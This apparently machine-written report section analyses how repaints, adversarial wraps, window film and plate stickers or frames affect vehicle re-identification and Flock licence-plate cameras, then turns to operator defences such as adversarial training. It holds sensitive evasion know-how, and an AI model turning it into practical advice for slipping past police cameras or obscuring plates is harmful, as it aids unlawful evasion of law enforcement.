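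## Wraps, repaints and other ordinary changes of appearance

Ordinary concealment is any change of appearance that was not computed against a model. One example is a plain wrap, the baseline that a computed pattern has to outperform. Others are a new colour, added or removed decals, a roof rack, different wheels, a repaired dent, or a cover on a parked car. Drivers make most of these changes for reasons unrelated to cameras.

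### What each change leaves visible

*Front-to-Back* (2026) is a benchmark in which vision-language models match the front of a vehicle to one of several rear views. With full-colour pictures, the models may use body type, outline, colour or livery, roofline, windows, lights, wheels, cargo structure, markings and accessories. Of these cues, a repaint changes only the colour and markings. In another version of the task, the models get only a mask of the vehicle and may use its outline, proportions, roofline, wheel placement, cargo structure and visible accessories.

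| Change | What it alters | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint or plain wrap | Colour, decals, light scratches | Shape, dents, lights, wheels, glass, roof fittings, items behind the windscreen |
| Decals removed | Markings | Colour and everything in the row above |
| Decals added | Markings, which become more distinctive | Everything else |
| Roof rack added or removed | Roofline | Colour, body, lights, wheels |
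| New wheels | Wheel design | Everything else, including wheel position |
| Damage repaired | Dents, scratches, broken lights | Everything else |
| Side windows darkened | View of the interior | The whole exterior and the windscreen |
| Cover on a parked car | Almost everything | Rough size, outline and location |

The small items in the right-hand column matter because thousands of cars share a model and a colour. *Learning a Repression Network for Precise Vehicle Search* (2017) lists custom paintwork, decorations and scratches as the marks that distinguish such cars. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) gives the example of two similar white minivans, one with a damaged tail light. A respray changes neither the broken light nor the stickers inside the windscreen. The model in *Discriminative-Region Attention and Orthogonal-View Generation Model for Vehicle Re-Identification* (2022) locates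 both lights and annual inspection stickers.

Software that identifies a car's make and model also relies largely on parts that a wrap doesn't cover. Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, trained classifiers on 24,945 pictures from police cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná. Their best one identified the model correctly in 91% of pictures and the make in 94%. In their published example, a map of the influential regions showed that the make classifier relied mainly on the manufacturer's badge, and the model classifier on other features, such as the headlights. Removing the badge may therefore prevent the software from recognizing the make directly but leave the model identifiable, and the make can be inferred from the model.

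Hiding a cue can have a different effect from changing it. *Front-to-Back* instructs the models to treat a hidden feature as unknown, not as a mismatch, so a car whose wheels are out of view remains a candidate, but one in the wrong colour may be ruled out. A car cover hides nearly every cue, but only while the car is parked, and cameras along the route may already have recorded the car without it.

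### How far re-ID depends on colour

Researchers have fairly good evidence that a model can recognise cars without ever learning from colour, which favours the camera network. This is a separate question from how a model that did learn from colour performs when a car's colour changes.

Crawford, McDermott and colleagues (2023), in *UniCat*, used pictures of 100 vehicles taken simultaneously by ordinary colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras. They trained a separate model on each kind of picture and tested it on the same kind. The table gives the results in per cent for two common network designs, ViT-B and ResNet-50.

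| Pictures | mAP, ViT-B | Rank-1, ViT-B | mAP, ResNet-50 | Rank-1, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 58.4 | 80.2 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| Near-infrared | 51.4 | 71.5 | 46.0 | 67.3 |
| Thermal | 46.1 | 76.0 | 52.5 | 82.5 |

mAP was 7 to 9 points lower with near-infrared images than with colour images, so most of the performance remained without visible colour. With ResNet-50, rank-1 accuracy was higher on thermal images than on colour ones. Infrared images also differ from colour images in contrast and glare, among other things, so the gap doesn't isolate the contribution of colour.

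In *Methods of the Vehicle Re-identification*, Nafzi, Brauckmann and Glasmachers (2020) trained a re-ID network on greyscale images alone. It reached a rank-1 accuracy of 55% on the VRIC set of traffic pictures, against 47% for the best earlier method they compared it with, and 66% against 63% on another set, VehicleID. The results show that a competitive re-ID model can do without hue. They don't show that greyscale is better than colour, because the network had the advantage of earlier training on about eight million pictures to recognise makes, models and model years.

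Such a model would not notice some repaints at all. The usual conversion to grey is

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue values of a pixel, from 0 to 255. Pure red (255, 0, 0) becomes a grey of 76, and a strong blue (0, 81, 255) becomes 77. A car that went from that red to that blue would look the same to a greyscale model, while one that went from black to white would still look very different.

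The evidence on models that do learn from colour is older and less direct, but it suggests that repainting a car helps its driver avoid re-identification. *Attribute-guided Feature Learning Network for Vehicle Re-identification* (2020) plotted the embeddings of VeRi-776 test pictures and found that vehicles of the same colour or type lay close together. The paper calls colour and type "major cues". A repaint should therefore move a car's embedding from one group to another.

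Some systems make the effect stronger by design. *Attribute-guided Feature Extraction and Augmentation Robust Learning for Vehicle Re-identification* (2020) uses separate networks to label each picture's colour and vehicle type, then adjusts the distance between a query $q$ and a gallery picture $g$ when the labels differ. In effect, the rule is

$$d_{\text{new}}(q,g)=d_{\text{old}}(q,g)+\delta_t\,[T_q\ne T_g]+\delta_c\,[C_q\ne C_g]$$

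Here $T$ is the type, $C$ is the colour, each bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, and $\delta_t$ and $\delta_c$ are fixed penalties. As an invented example, suppose a repainted car is at a distance of 0.35 from its old picture, and a different car in the old colour is at 0.50. A colour penalty of 0.2 raises the true match's distance to 0.55, so the different car ranks first. The penalty usually helps because few cars change colour between two cameras, but it works against the correct match when a car has been repainted.

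Training can make a re-ID model less dependent on colour. *Eliminate Deviation with Deviation for Data Augmentation* (2021), which deals with pictures of people, argues that colour sometimes leads a model to the wrong match. Its method turns some training pictures grey, either entirely or within a random rectangle, so that the model has to learn other features as well.

Colour also helps less in real traffic than in some test sets, because most cars are white, black, silver or grey. *Object Re-identification via Spatial-temporal Fusion Networks and Causal Identity Matching* (2024) introduced Vehicle-3I, a dataset in which 94% of the vehicles have no hue. One baseline model scored a mAP of 85% on VeRi-776 and 66% on Vehicle-3I. The datasets differ in other ways, but the paper describes the lack of colour as a significant difficulty.

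Even without a repaint, the same vehicle can appear in different colours under different cameras and lighting, according to *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future* (2021). Nafzi and colleagues found that silver cars in sunlight matched white ones. Infrared pictures taken at night may show no colour at all, and they make up 21.5% of the pictures that Lima and colleagues collected. Other cues were also harder to read in these pictures, which accounted for 43% of the errors in naming a car's model.

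### Unfamiliar cars

A changed car might also be harder to recognise if it looks unlike the cars in the training data. In tests by Ben Mabrouk and colleagues, vehicle types absent from training gained some protection this way. In both datasets they examined, at least 90% of the vehicles in the test set had several lookalikes of the same type, model and colour in the training set, so high scores may depend a good deal on that resemblance.

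On VeRI-Wild, a larger dataset than VeRi-776, all three models scored about 99% mAP on familiar types. On unfamiliar types, they scored 80 to 84% when matching front views to front views, but only 50 to 57% when matching front views to rear views. Front-to-rear matching relies on colour, so it is also where a repaint should make new pictures hardest to match with old ones.

These scores don't estimate the effect of a repaint, because the team changed the type of vehicle but not the paint. A wrap leaves a saloon's shape as familiar as before, and a common grey is familiar too. If unfamiliarity protects any car, it is more likely to protect one with a finish that is rare in the training pictures, but people also notice such a car more.

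### No car before and after

No public dataset seems to label pictures of the same car before and after a repaint, which a direct test would need. The standard datasets cover too little time to contain many such pairs by chance. VeRi-776 covers less than a day and VERI-Wild covers a month. In 2019, *A survey of advances in vision-based vehicle re-identification* listed long-term re-ID as a problem that existing datasets could not address, since a vehicle is more likely to have changed when more time passes between two pictures.

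A newer dataset closes part of this gap. In *Mixture of Enhanced-View Experts for Multi-Query Vehicle ReID and A Large-Scale Benchmark*, Zheng, Zhen and colleagues (2026) followed 1,090 vehicles for a year through a city's traffic cameras. The average vehicle appears on 67.5 cameras. The difficulties they list are changes in viewpoint, resolution, background and lighting, and partial occlusion. They don't mention repaints, although a few of the vehicles may well have had one.

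Their results show how hard a car is to follow over a year even when nobody has tried to disguise it. TransReID, one of the models that Ben Mabrouk and colleagues tested, scored a mAP of 81% on VeRi-776 but 56% on the year-long set when it searched with a single picture. The first result was still correct for 84% of queries. Finding every picture of a car was much harder, and Zheng and colleagues measure that with

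$$\text{INP}=\frac{|G|}{R_{\text{hard}}}$$

where $|G|$ is the number of correct pictures in the gallery and $R_{\text{hard}}$ is the position of the last one in the ranking. TransReID averaged 2.8%. The gallery holds about 85 pictures of each car, so for a typical car a score of 2.8% means going through roughly 3,000 results to find them all.

Investigators get better results when they search with several pictures of a car. Averaging the embeddings of three pictures raised TransReID's mAP from 56% to 66%, and a model that Zheng and colleagues built for such searches reached 69%. Any future test of repainted cars will need controls that haven't been repainted, photographed over the same period. Otherwise, researchers will attribute to the paint failures that time and lighting cause by themselves.

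Edited pictures can partly substitute for photographs of repainted cars. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (Orrú, Foggiatto and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to recolour cars in the Paraná pictures while keeping the pose, background and image quality. Two people checked each of the 14,040 edits, and both accepted only 6,028, or 43%. The team used the accepted edits to train a colour classifier, not to test re-ID. A re-ID test would have to compare each recoloured picture with real pictures of the same car other than its original, since a model could match it to the original by the background alone.

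Operators of plate-reading cameras could test re-identification on cars that have actually changed colour more easily than university researchers can. A car normally keeps its plate when it is repainted or wrapped, so the operators' archives already link images from before and after the change.

### When a change hides a car and when it marks it out

A repaint takes a car out of one group of lookalikes and puts it into another, and the sizes of the two groups decide how much it helps. If $N$ cars pass, the number that fit a description is about

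$$n=N\,p_{\text{model}}\,p_{\text{colour}}\,p_{\text{detail}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of the remaining cars that fit that part of the description.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 cars pass a city's cameras in one day and 1,000 of them are the same model of hatchback. If a quarter of those hatchbacks are grey and 0.2% are orange, a search for a grey one leaves 250 candidates, while a search for an orange one leaves 2. Both counts include the car being sought.

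| The driver's car | Search by old colour | Search by new colour | Search by model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, now orange | Misses it | 2 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
| Orange, now grey | Misses it | 250 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
| Grey, now another common colour | Misses it | About 250 candidates | 1,000 candidates |

Once the investigator learns the new colour, perhaps from a witness, a garage invoice or a plate read, the grey car that became orange is 125 times easier to pick out than before, and the orange car that became grey is 125 times harder.

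Details narrow a search in the same way. If one grey hatchback in 20 has a roof rack, a search that includes the rack leaves about 12 of the 250, and one that includes a dent on a particular door may leave a single car. Adding a large decal also makes a car easier to single out. Removing the rack or repairing the door returns the car to the larger group.

A common colour hides a car much less well over short periods. If the 100,000 cars are spread evenly over the day, about 700 pass in any ten minutes, and fewer than two of those are grey hatchbacks of this model. A tracker that can estimate when the car should reach the next camera therefore has few similar cars to rule out, whatever the car's colour.

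The shares in the example are close to real ones. Orrú and colleagues found that 40% of the cars in the Paraná pictures were white and 0.25% were orange, excluding pictures with no reliable colour. White, silver, black and grey together make up 83%. Knowing that a car is white therefore reduces the number of candidate cars by a factor of 2.5, while knowing that it is orange reduces it by a factor of about 400. Cars listed as multicoloured in the records or by annotators make up 2%, and most patterned wraps would presumably fall into this group.

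Software errors make these counts less accurate. Orrú and colleagues' best system named the colour correctly in 94.6% of pictures, but its accuracy was only 79.7% when averaged equally across colours, because it did worse on rare ones. If such a system wrongly labelled 1% of the other hatchbacks orange, a search for the orange one would return about 12 cars instead of 2, still far fewer than 250. The system often labelled multicoloured cars white, typically when little of the second colour was visible. A search by colour label might therefore miss a patterned car that a search by embedding would find at once.

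The most common avoidable mistakes were calling grey cars black and silver cars white. Changing a car's colour to a similar neutral shade may therefore do very little to conceal it, since an experienced investigator would already allow for such mistakes.

An investigator who suspects a repaint can also leave colour out of the search. Nafzi and colleagues describe a search that first finds every vehicle of the right shape, in any colour, and then filters the results by a chosen colour. In their demonstration, they used a picture of an orange Hummer to find a white one. Without the colour filter, the same search would return the driver's hatchback among the 1,000 both before and after the wrap.

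### Registered colours and darkened windows

In Great Britain, the keeper of a car must tell the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency when its colour changes, and a full wrap in a new colour presumably counts. The agency then records the new colour with the plate number and corrects the registration certificate. If the keeper doesn't report the change, the recorded colour won't match daylight pictures of the car.

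Software could check for such mismatches, but it would currently raise too many false alarms. In tests by Lima and colleagues, the colour classifier's output differed from the true label in 6.5% of the pictures where the plate was read correctly. At that rate, 100,000 correctly read cars would produce 6,500 false alarms. If another 100 cars had an unregistered new colour and the software detected them all, they would make up about 1.5% of the alarms. Requiring the same mismatch at several cameras would remove many errors, but a car whose shade is consistently misclassified would still trigger false alarms.

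The same problem affects how researchers build their datasets. Lima and colleagues looked up each plate in the Brazilian vehicle register and compared the entry with the picture. When the two disagreed, they assumed they had misread the plate and read it again. A car with an unregistered repaint would look like a misread plate.

Window film can hide the driver and the contents of a car, but the law limits its use on the windscreen and front side windows, where cameras have the clearest view. For cars first used since April 1985, Britain's construction and use regulations require the windscreen to let through at least 75% of light and the front side windows at least 70%. They set no such limit for the rear windows, so a driver can darken those, but any permit, sticker or ornament behind the windscreen stays visible. California's Vehicle Code permits clear film on the front side windows only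 if the glass and film together let through at least 70% of light.

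## Tests against licence plate cameras in use

The best-known road test of a patterned car used a Toyota Yaris. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* reported in September 2026 that a Flock camera kept detecting the car after a team wrapped its body in an adversarial pattern. The camera failed to trigger only once the team had wrapped the windows too. Carscoops' first report on the car, in August, had not mentioned the windows. Legal limits on window film are strictest at the front of the car.

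The academic tests described so far used detectors that anyone can download. Flock Safety, an American company that leases cameras to police forces and neighbourhood groups, runs a closed system, so outsiders have to infer how it works from marketing pages, dismantled units and leaked files. These sources conflict on a point that determines what a wrap could achieve.

### What a Flock camera records

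Lieberman (2026), in *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR*, a post on the company's own site, says police can search by make, body type, colour, decals, bumper stickers, racks and toolboxes as well as by plate number. The post also lists temporary plates and vehicles with no plate. A brochure from Flock Safety adds plates that are partly visible or covered. According to the company presentation that Schneier quotes, police can also search for several vehicles they believe are travelling together, so a wrapped car might be traced through an ordinary one it follows.

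A missing plate can therefore help narrow a search. In the invented city used earlier, 250 of the 100,000 cars that pass in a day are grey hatchbacks of one model. If 2% of all cars have no readable plate, limiting the search to hatchbacks without one reduces the 250 to about five.

Lieberman says that Flock's network handles more than 20 billion vehicle reads a month across 49 states and deletes the data after 30 days unless the customer needs a different period. She puts the capture rate at over 99% in clear and rainy conditions and over 98% at dawn and dusk, and character-reading accuracy at over 96%. If the 96% applies to captured plates, the cameras read about 95% of passing plates correctly by day, slightly better than the 93% that British police systems must reach.

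Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports far worse results from at least one customer, the town of Roseville, California, which found that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. At a site like that, the cameras would misread most unaltered plates, so a trial could not show whether a sticker or wrap worked unless it included an unaltered car for comparison.

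### What starts a capture

A pattern that fools the vehicle detector could prevent any record from being made if the camera saves a picture only after the detector finds a car. If motion alone triggers the camera, it saves the picture anyway, and the pattern can only disrupt the software's analysis of it.

Most of the evidence from Flock Safety and from dismantled units suggests that motion triggers the company's cameras. Flock Safety says that its plate readers record still images "when triggered by motion". CEHRP (2022) took apart an older unit, found a motion sensor, and concluded that people and bicycles would probably set it off as well. The security researcher Jon Gaines found pictures that cameras had stored when triggered inside the factory, where there was presumably no traffic; his work is summarised in SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation's Largest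 Private Surveillance Network* (2026). According to the company's brochure, the camera sends its pictures to the cloud, where software reads the plate and labels the vehicle.

Bill Swearingen, who designed the pattern on the Yaris, gives a different account. According to Carscoops, he says the camera doesn't take and save a photograph unless it detects a car with at least 75% confidence.

Both accounts could be right. A motion sensor might trigger the camera and a detector might then discard pictures without vehicles, much as a motion check starts the detector in Lin and colleagues' system. The behaviour may also have changed between generations of camera. A transcript on Coconote, apparently of one of Benn Jordan's videos about these cameras, suggests a third possibility, that the software looks first for the plate, or for a rectangle near features such as tail lights. A pattern on the bodywork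 would do little against that, because it leaves the plate and the lights uncovered.

In September 2026, the transparency group Distributed Denial of Secrets published the contents of a working Flock camera that someone had taken from its pole in Wauwatosa, Wisconsin. The files include 19 apps that Flock built. They may settle the question, but the analysis that SimeonOnSecurity reports mostly covers security flaws rather than how the camera decides what to keep.

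A pattern also has to work in more than one picture. The camera takes roughly six to 12 still images of each passing vehicle, according to a ZDNET article quoted by beSpacific. If a pattern worked in 90% of pictures and the pictures were independent, it would work in all of them 53% of the time with six pictures and 28% of the time with 12.

### What the 31 million tests were

Swearingen's project is called noRecognition, and its main product is clothing. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) relays his interview with TechCrunch, published on 9 August. He began by trying to defeat single open-source detectors at home in Kansas City. He later built a reinforcement learning system that produces a pattern, runs detection software on it, and adjusts the pattern if the software still detects the person or object underneath. After a year and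 about 31 million tests, he said, the system had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he had tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI's face recognition.

Thirty-one million tests in a year is about one a second, so nearly all of them must have taken place in software. They were also steps in a search for a good pattern, and most were presumably failures that the system used to work out what to change. The total therefore shows how extensively Swearingen searched, but it doesn't measure how reliably the final pattern works.

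The 11 algorithms are less relevant to vehicles than the press reports imply. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an amateur radio blog's summary of the project's research page, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models, but no plate readers. Some, such as YOLOv5, also detect cars in their standard form, but the project scored them on people. The link to Flock therefore seems to be based on a shared type of software, and a pattern's effect can vary greatly even between two versions of YOLO, as the transfer results showed.

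One of the five person detectors came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera, which makes it a more realistic target than those academic studies usually test. The blog doesn't name the camera's make. In simulation, patterns covering a whole garment hid the wearer from this detector in 148 of 240 tests (62%).

The claim to have defeated all 11 also needs qualification, because different patterns evidently beat different models and a car can carry only one of them. In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that he has solved the problem of beating any single model and is now searching for one pattern that works on many at once.

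### The Yaris in August and in September

The drive at Def Con took place on Friday 7 August 2026. Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, had helped wrap the Yaris. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch. Cluley (2026) adds that Swearingen had found the wheels a challenge.

The September report describes three stages of testing. The camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence when the Yaris had no wrap. It still detected the car when the body was wrapped, though at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera did not trigger when the windows were wrapped as well.

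Carscoops attributes the body wrap's failure to the fact that the cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat signature. The wheels are a plausible explanation. Heat fits the result less well, because ordinary window glass already blocks most thermal radiation, so adding film should change the thermal image very little. The film greatly changed the visible image, which suggests that the camera's response depended at least partly on what the car looked like. This is modest evidence for Swearingen's account of how a capture works.

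Carscoops doesn't say whether the September report describes the drive at Def Con or a separate test. If it was the same test, the August reports omitted that a wrap on the body alone had failed. If it was a separate test and the car at Def Con had clear windows, the later test did not reproduce the August success. Either way, the first reports made the body wrap sound more effective than it was.

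The 75% threshold also makes this an easier target than most in the research literature. Lin and colleagues, for example, use a threshold of 0.35. At a threshold of 0.75, even the wrapped Peugeot's typical failure, a drop in score from 0.90 to 0.74, would have narrowly succeeded.

A claim that a camera missed a car can mean that the software detected no car, that a search of the records doesn't find the plate number, or that no picture exists. The accounts of the Yaris differ on these points.

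| Account | Did the software find a car? | Was a picture kept? | Was the plate read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carscoops, August | No | The camera recorded the car | Not stated |
| Cluley, August | It logged nothing | The camera recorded the car | Apparently not |
| Carscoops, September, body wrapped | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Carscoops, September, windows wrapped too | No | Apparently not | Not stated |

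If the August accounts are right about the picture, and the camera sent its images on, an investigator who knew roughly when the car passed might still have found it by looking through them. The September account implies that there were no images to look through.

Cluley notes that the pattern covers the body of the car but leaves the number plate visible, since obscuring a plate is illegal. If the camera discards pictures in which it finds no car, the visible plate makes no difference. If another part of the system looks for plates directly, it may have recorded the Yaris's number in the database even if the car detector missed the car. A customer with access to the system could have checked afterwards by searching for the plate, the place and the minute. Neither Carscoops nor Cluley mentions anyone doing so.

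### How much one pass can establish

The Yaris result is some evidence that the film had an effect, but its strength depends on how many passes the team made. If Flock's capture rate of over 99% applied to this camera, it would miss a plain car less than once in 100 passes, so a miss on the only attempt would be good evidence. Over ten passes, the chance of at least one accidental miss would be almost 10% even if the wrap did nothing. Carscoops doesn't give the number of passes, or the speed, distance or time of day.

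A single success says very little about how *often* the wrap works. If the true chance of escaping is $p$, the chance of escaping $n$ times in a row is $p^n$. Values of $p$ for which $p^n$ is below 5% are usually treated as ruled out, which leaves

$$p\ \ge\ 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Passes, all undetected | Lowest escape rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A wrap that fails 19 times out of 20 could still get the Yaris past the camera undetected once. To show that the wrap works at least nine times in ten, the car would have to pass the camera 29 times with no detections, and the result would apply only to one camera in one kind of light.

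The missing controls are a bigger problem than the missing repeats. Windows help make a car recognisable, so covering them might confuse a detector whatever the film looked like. According to hamradio.my, Swearingen's clothing tests compare each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size and count only the difference. If black cloth hides the wearer in 10% of tests and the pattern does so in 65%, the pattern gets credit for 55 percentage points. The published accounts of the Yaris test describe no such comparison. Testing a car covered in black film, windows included, would have provided one, and testing a car with only its windows covered would have shown how much the glass mattered by itself.

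It is also unclear who ran the camera. Cluley calls it live, but the team knew its confidence level at each stage, which no driver on a public road would know. They may have had help from someone with access to its software, or used a camera of their own. A camera outside a customer's network could have older software or different settings, and might not be connected to a police database.

The people who reported success also had something to gain from it. Swearingen launched a crowdfunding campaign in the week of Def Con to raise $5,000. Fast Company put the total at more than $40,000 later in August, and by the end of the month it had passed $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The campaign offered neck gaiters, T-shirts, sweatshirts, stickers and patches, so the test on a car also advertised clothing. Donut Media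 needed a good video. These interests don't make the result false, and Donut Media's test, as Carscoops described it, also showed that the body wrap failed.

Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera makers can't train their software on them. The secrecy may protect the patterns, but it also stops independent researchers from testing them. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. It seems fair to hold car patterns to the same standard. Neither Carscoops nor Cluley includes a comment from Flock.

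No further test of a wrapped car against a Flock camera seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, Chemello (2026) reported in *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* that the cameras can still record plates in infrared even with bin bags over them. Since a printed pattern may partly disappear in infrared, any repeat of the Yaris test should include passes at night.

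### Stickers and frames on the plate

A driver could attack the plate reader instead of disguising the car. The aim can be disruption, where the software misreads the plate or finds none, or impersonation, where it reads a number the attacker chose.

Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker for the plate. According to Carscoops, people can read the plate through it, but the software has trouble finding or reading the characters. Carscoops adds that an officer directly behind the car would probably not notice the sticker, whereas the Yaris is conspicuous. The title of DeFlockILM's *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026) overstates the effect, because a sticker that garbles the characters still leaves the camera with a good picture of the car.

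Max Harari's Scarecrow project puts the pattern on the frame around the plate instead of on the plate itself. The Blaze reports that the software computes a greyscale pattern intended to "suppress detection" while the plate stays legible to the naked eye. The pattern targets the step that finds the plate, before the system reads any characters. A grey pattern has an advantage over coloured wraps because it has no hues to lose when a camera switches to infrared, but its inks would still have to reflect infrared differently from one another.

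A demonstration published in April 2026 tested both disruption and impersonation on a single open-source plate reader, using an attack designed to be street-legal in Texas. As with most attacks on car detectors, success on software that the attacker can inspect doesn't establish success on Flock's.

The demonstration's tests cover distance, angle and light, which are the main physical obstacles. Distance and angle matter so much for a frame because its sides are narrow. If an American plate, which is 30.5 cm wide, spans 100 pixels, each pixel covers about 3 mm, and a frame side 1.5 cm wide gets only five pixels. Doubling the distance or viewing the plate from 60 degrees to one side reduces that to two or three. A car body has hundreds of times more area than a frame, so it gives an attacker much more room for a pattern that survives these losses.

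Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* describes a driver in Queens, New York, who paid $56 for two pieces of anti-camera film from a company called Alite. Police found the film on the plate and issued a ticket. The seller conceded to CBS that some modern cameras might still pick up the plate, because their infrared flash may be too weak to produce the intended glare, and because headlights, street lamps or sunlight can reduce the effect. The film relies on reflection rather than a computed pattern, but a computed pattern would have to work under the same lighting conditions.

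| Method | What it targets | What a success would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrap on the car | The car detector | Possibly a picture and a plate read |
| Jordan's sticker | Finding or reading the characters | A picture, the car's appearance, perhaps a wrong number |
| Scarecrow frame | Finding the plate | A picture and a car listed as having no plate |
| Texas demonstration | Reading the plate | A picture with no number, a wrong one or a chosen one |

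Carscoops suggested in August that the cameras might never catch a car that had both the wrap and the sticker. Nobody seems to have tested the combination. Using both could help if the system looks for cars and plates independently, because the driver must then defeat both searches. But the sticker adds nothing if the system already makes no record when it fails to detect the car. If it detects the car in even one of a dozen pictures, the record will show a brightly patterned Yaris whose plate the software could not read.

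If an impersonation attack makes the plate reader report a stranger's number, police may stop the stranger. Wrong matches also happen without an attack. Cluley mentions innocent drivers whom police stopped at gunpoint after such matches, and Jalopnik cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars that Flock cameras had flagged as stolen were false alarms. Lieberman's post advises investigators to compare the plate with the picture, the state, the make and the colour before they act. That check would expose many impersonations, because the impersonated number usually belongs to a different kind of car.

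### The law on plates

Obscuring a plate is illegal in most American states, according to Motor1. Section 5201 of California's Vehicle Code covers reading by machines as well as people. It prohibits any frame, border, shield or other product that "obstructs or impairs the reading or recognition" of a plate by an electronic device that police or a toll operator run.

The makers of the sticker and the frame stress that people can still read the plate, but this is no defence under the Californian rule. A frame is unlawful there because it fools a police camera, so one that has no effect on the camera may be legal. The Texas demonstration shows that its designers thought another state's law was more permissive.

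The law on wraps is less settled. Cluley says it remains to be seen whether covering a car in such a pattern might itself become an offence. If a camera would have logged the number on an unwrapped car, a Californian prosecutor could perhaps argue that the wrap is a "product" that impairs the recognition of a plate, even though the plate itself is bare. The version of the Yaris that escaped the camera has a simpler problem, because its driver could no longer see out of the side windows.

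## How camera operators can respond

Once an operator finds out about a wrap, the quickest response is to lower the detector's confidence threshold. If Flock's cameras require 75% confidence, as Swearingen says, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let them detect a car that scores 0.74. Lowering YOLOv5's threshold would probably also recover most of the detections it missed on the wrapped Peugeot. A lower threshold also produces more false boxes from shadows, signs and reflections. If a pattern brings the score close to zero, lowering the threshold won't help, and the operator has to change the detector, look for the pattern itself or add another way of noticing cars.

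### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a detector on attacked pictures that carry the correct labels. In its full form, the program computes a fresh attack at every step, against the detector as it stands at that moment:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the detector's weights, $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct bounding boxes and $\Delta$ is the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

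A simpler version uses one finished pattern. Lyu and colleagues tried this in simulation with the kind of pattern they had printed for the full-size Audi. They trained their models further on 500 samples of the patterned car, using different camera set-ups from those in the test. On the model used to compute the pattern, average precision for the patterned car rose from 19% to 62%, the same as for a plain car before the extra training. Four other detection models remained between 3.5 and 24 points below their plain-car scores.

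This is the most direct evidence on vehicle camouflage, but it has three limitations. The team tested only the pattern used in training, so the models may have learned little more than to associate that pattern with cars. They don't report how well the retrained models find plain cars. Some of the gain may come from extra training on simulated images, since one segmentation model did better on the patterned car after retraining (61%) than on the plain car before (51%).

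Research on person detectors gives better evidence about unfamiliar patterns. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, train on two kinds of attack at once:

1. For about half the labelled objects in a picture, the program picks a random square inside the object's box. For a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box.
2. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half that most affect the detector's error.
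3. It changes the pixels in those squares strongly, by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, and every pixel in the picture faintly, by up to 1.6%.
4. The detector trains on the result with the original labels.

The random position keeps a detector from using the patch as a clue to where the bounding box should go. The table gives the AP50 of Faster R-CNN as a percentage. AdvTexture clothes carry a repeated abstract pattern, and AdvCaT clothes resemble ordinary four-colour camouflage. The attacker recomputed every pattern against each version of the detector.

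| Training | Plain photographs | Plain rendered people | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 86.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 92.5 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 92.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Protection therefore extended to full-body patterns, although the training pictures contained none, and accuracy on plain photographs fell by less than one point. The faint changes were essential, since training with strong patches alone gave an AP50 under 2% on both kinds of clothing. Doubling the patch width made the detector worse. Li and colleagues suspect that large, strong patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Protection also varied with the detector, and a transformer model with the same training scored only 17% against AdvTexture.

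YOLO detectors, the usual choice for roadside cameras, may be harder to protect. Li and colleagues left them out because their method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave YOLOv8 a different internal network so that they could train it on faint changes. The modified detector scored 66% on plain photographs of people, while Faster R-CNN with similar training scored 96%. They give no score for an ordinary YOLOv8, so it is unclear how much the training itself lowered the score, but an operator could hardly accept 66%.

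*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train detectors for fixed traffic cameras without computing attacks during training. Wang and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures. They first trained the detector normally, then on pictures with random coloured patches on the cars and everything outside the cars' bounding boxes blacked out. The last stage added the original pictures back, because the detector could otherwise learn to report anything that wasn't black. Average confidence on plain cars stayed above 0.90, and confidence on attacked cars was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defence. The gains were similar against printed patches. The method needs no labels beyond those for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attacked it only with patches on car roofs, so its value against a full wrap is unknown.

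### Finding and masking the pattern

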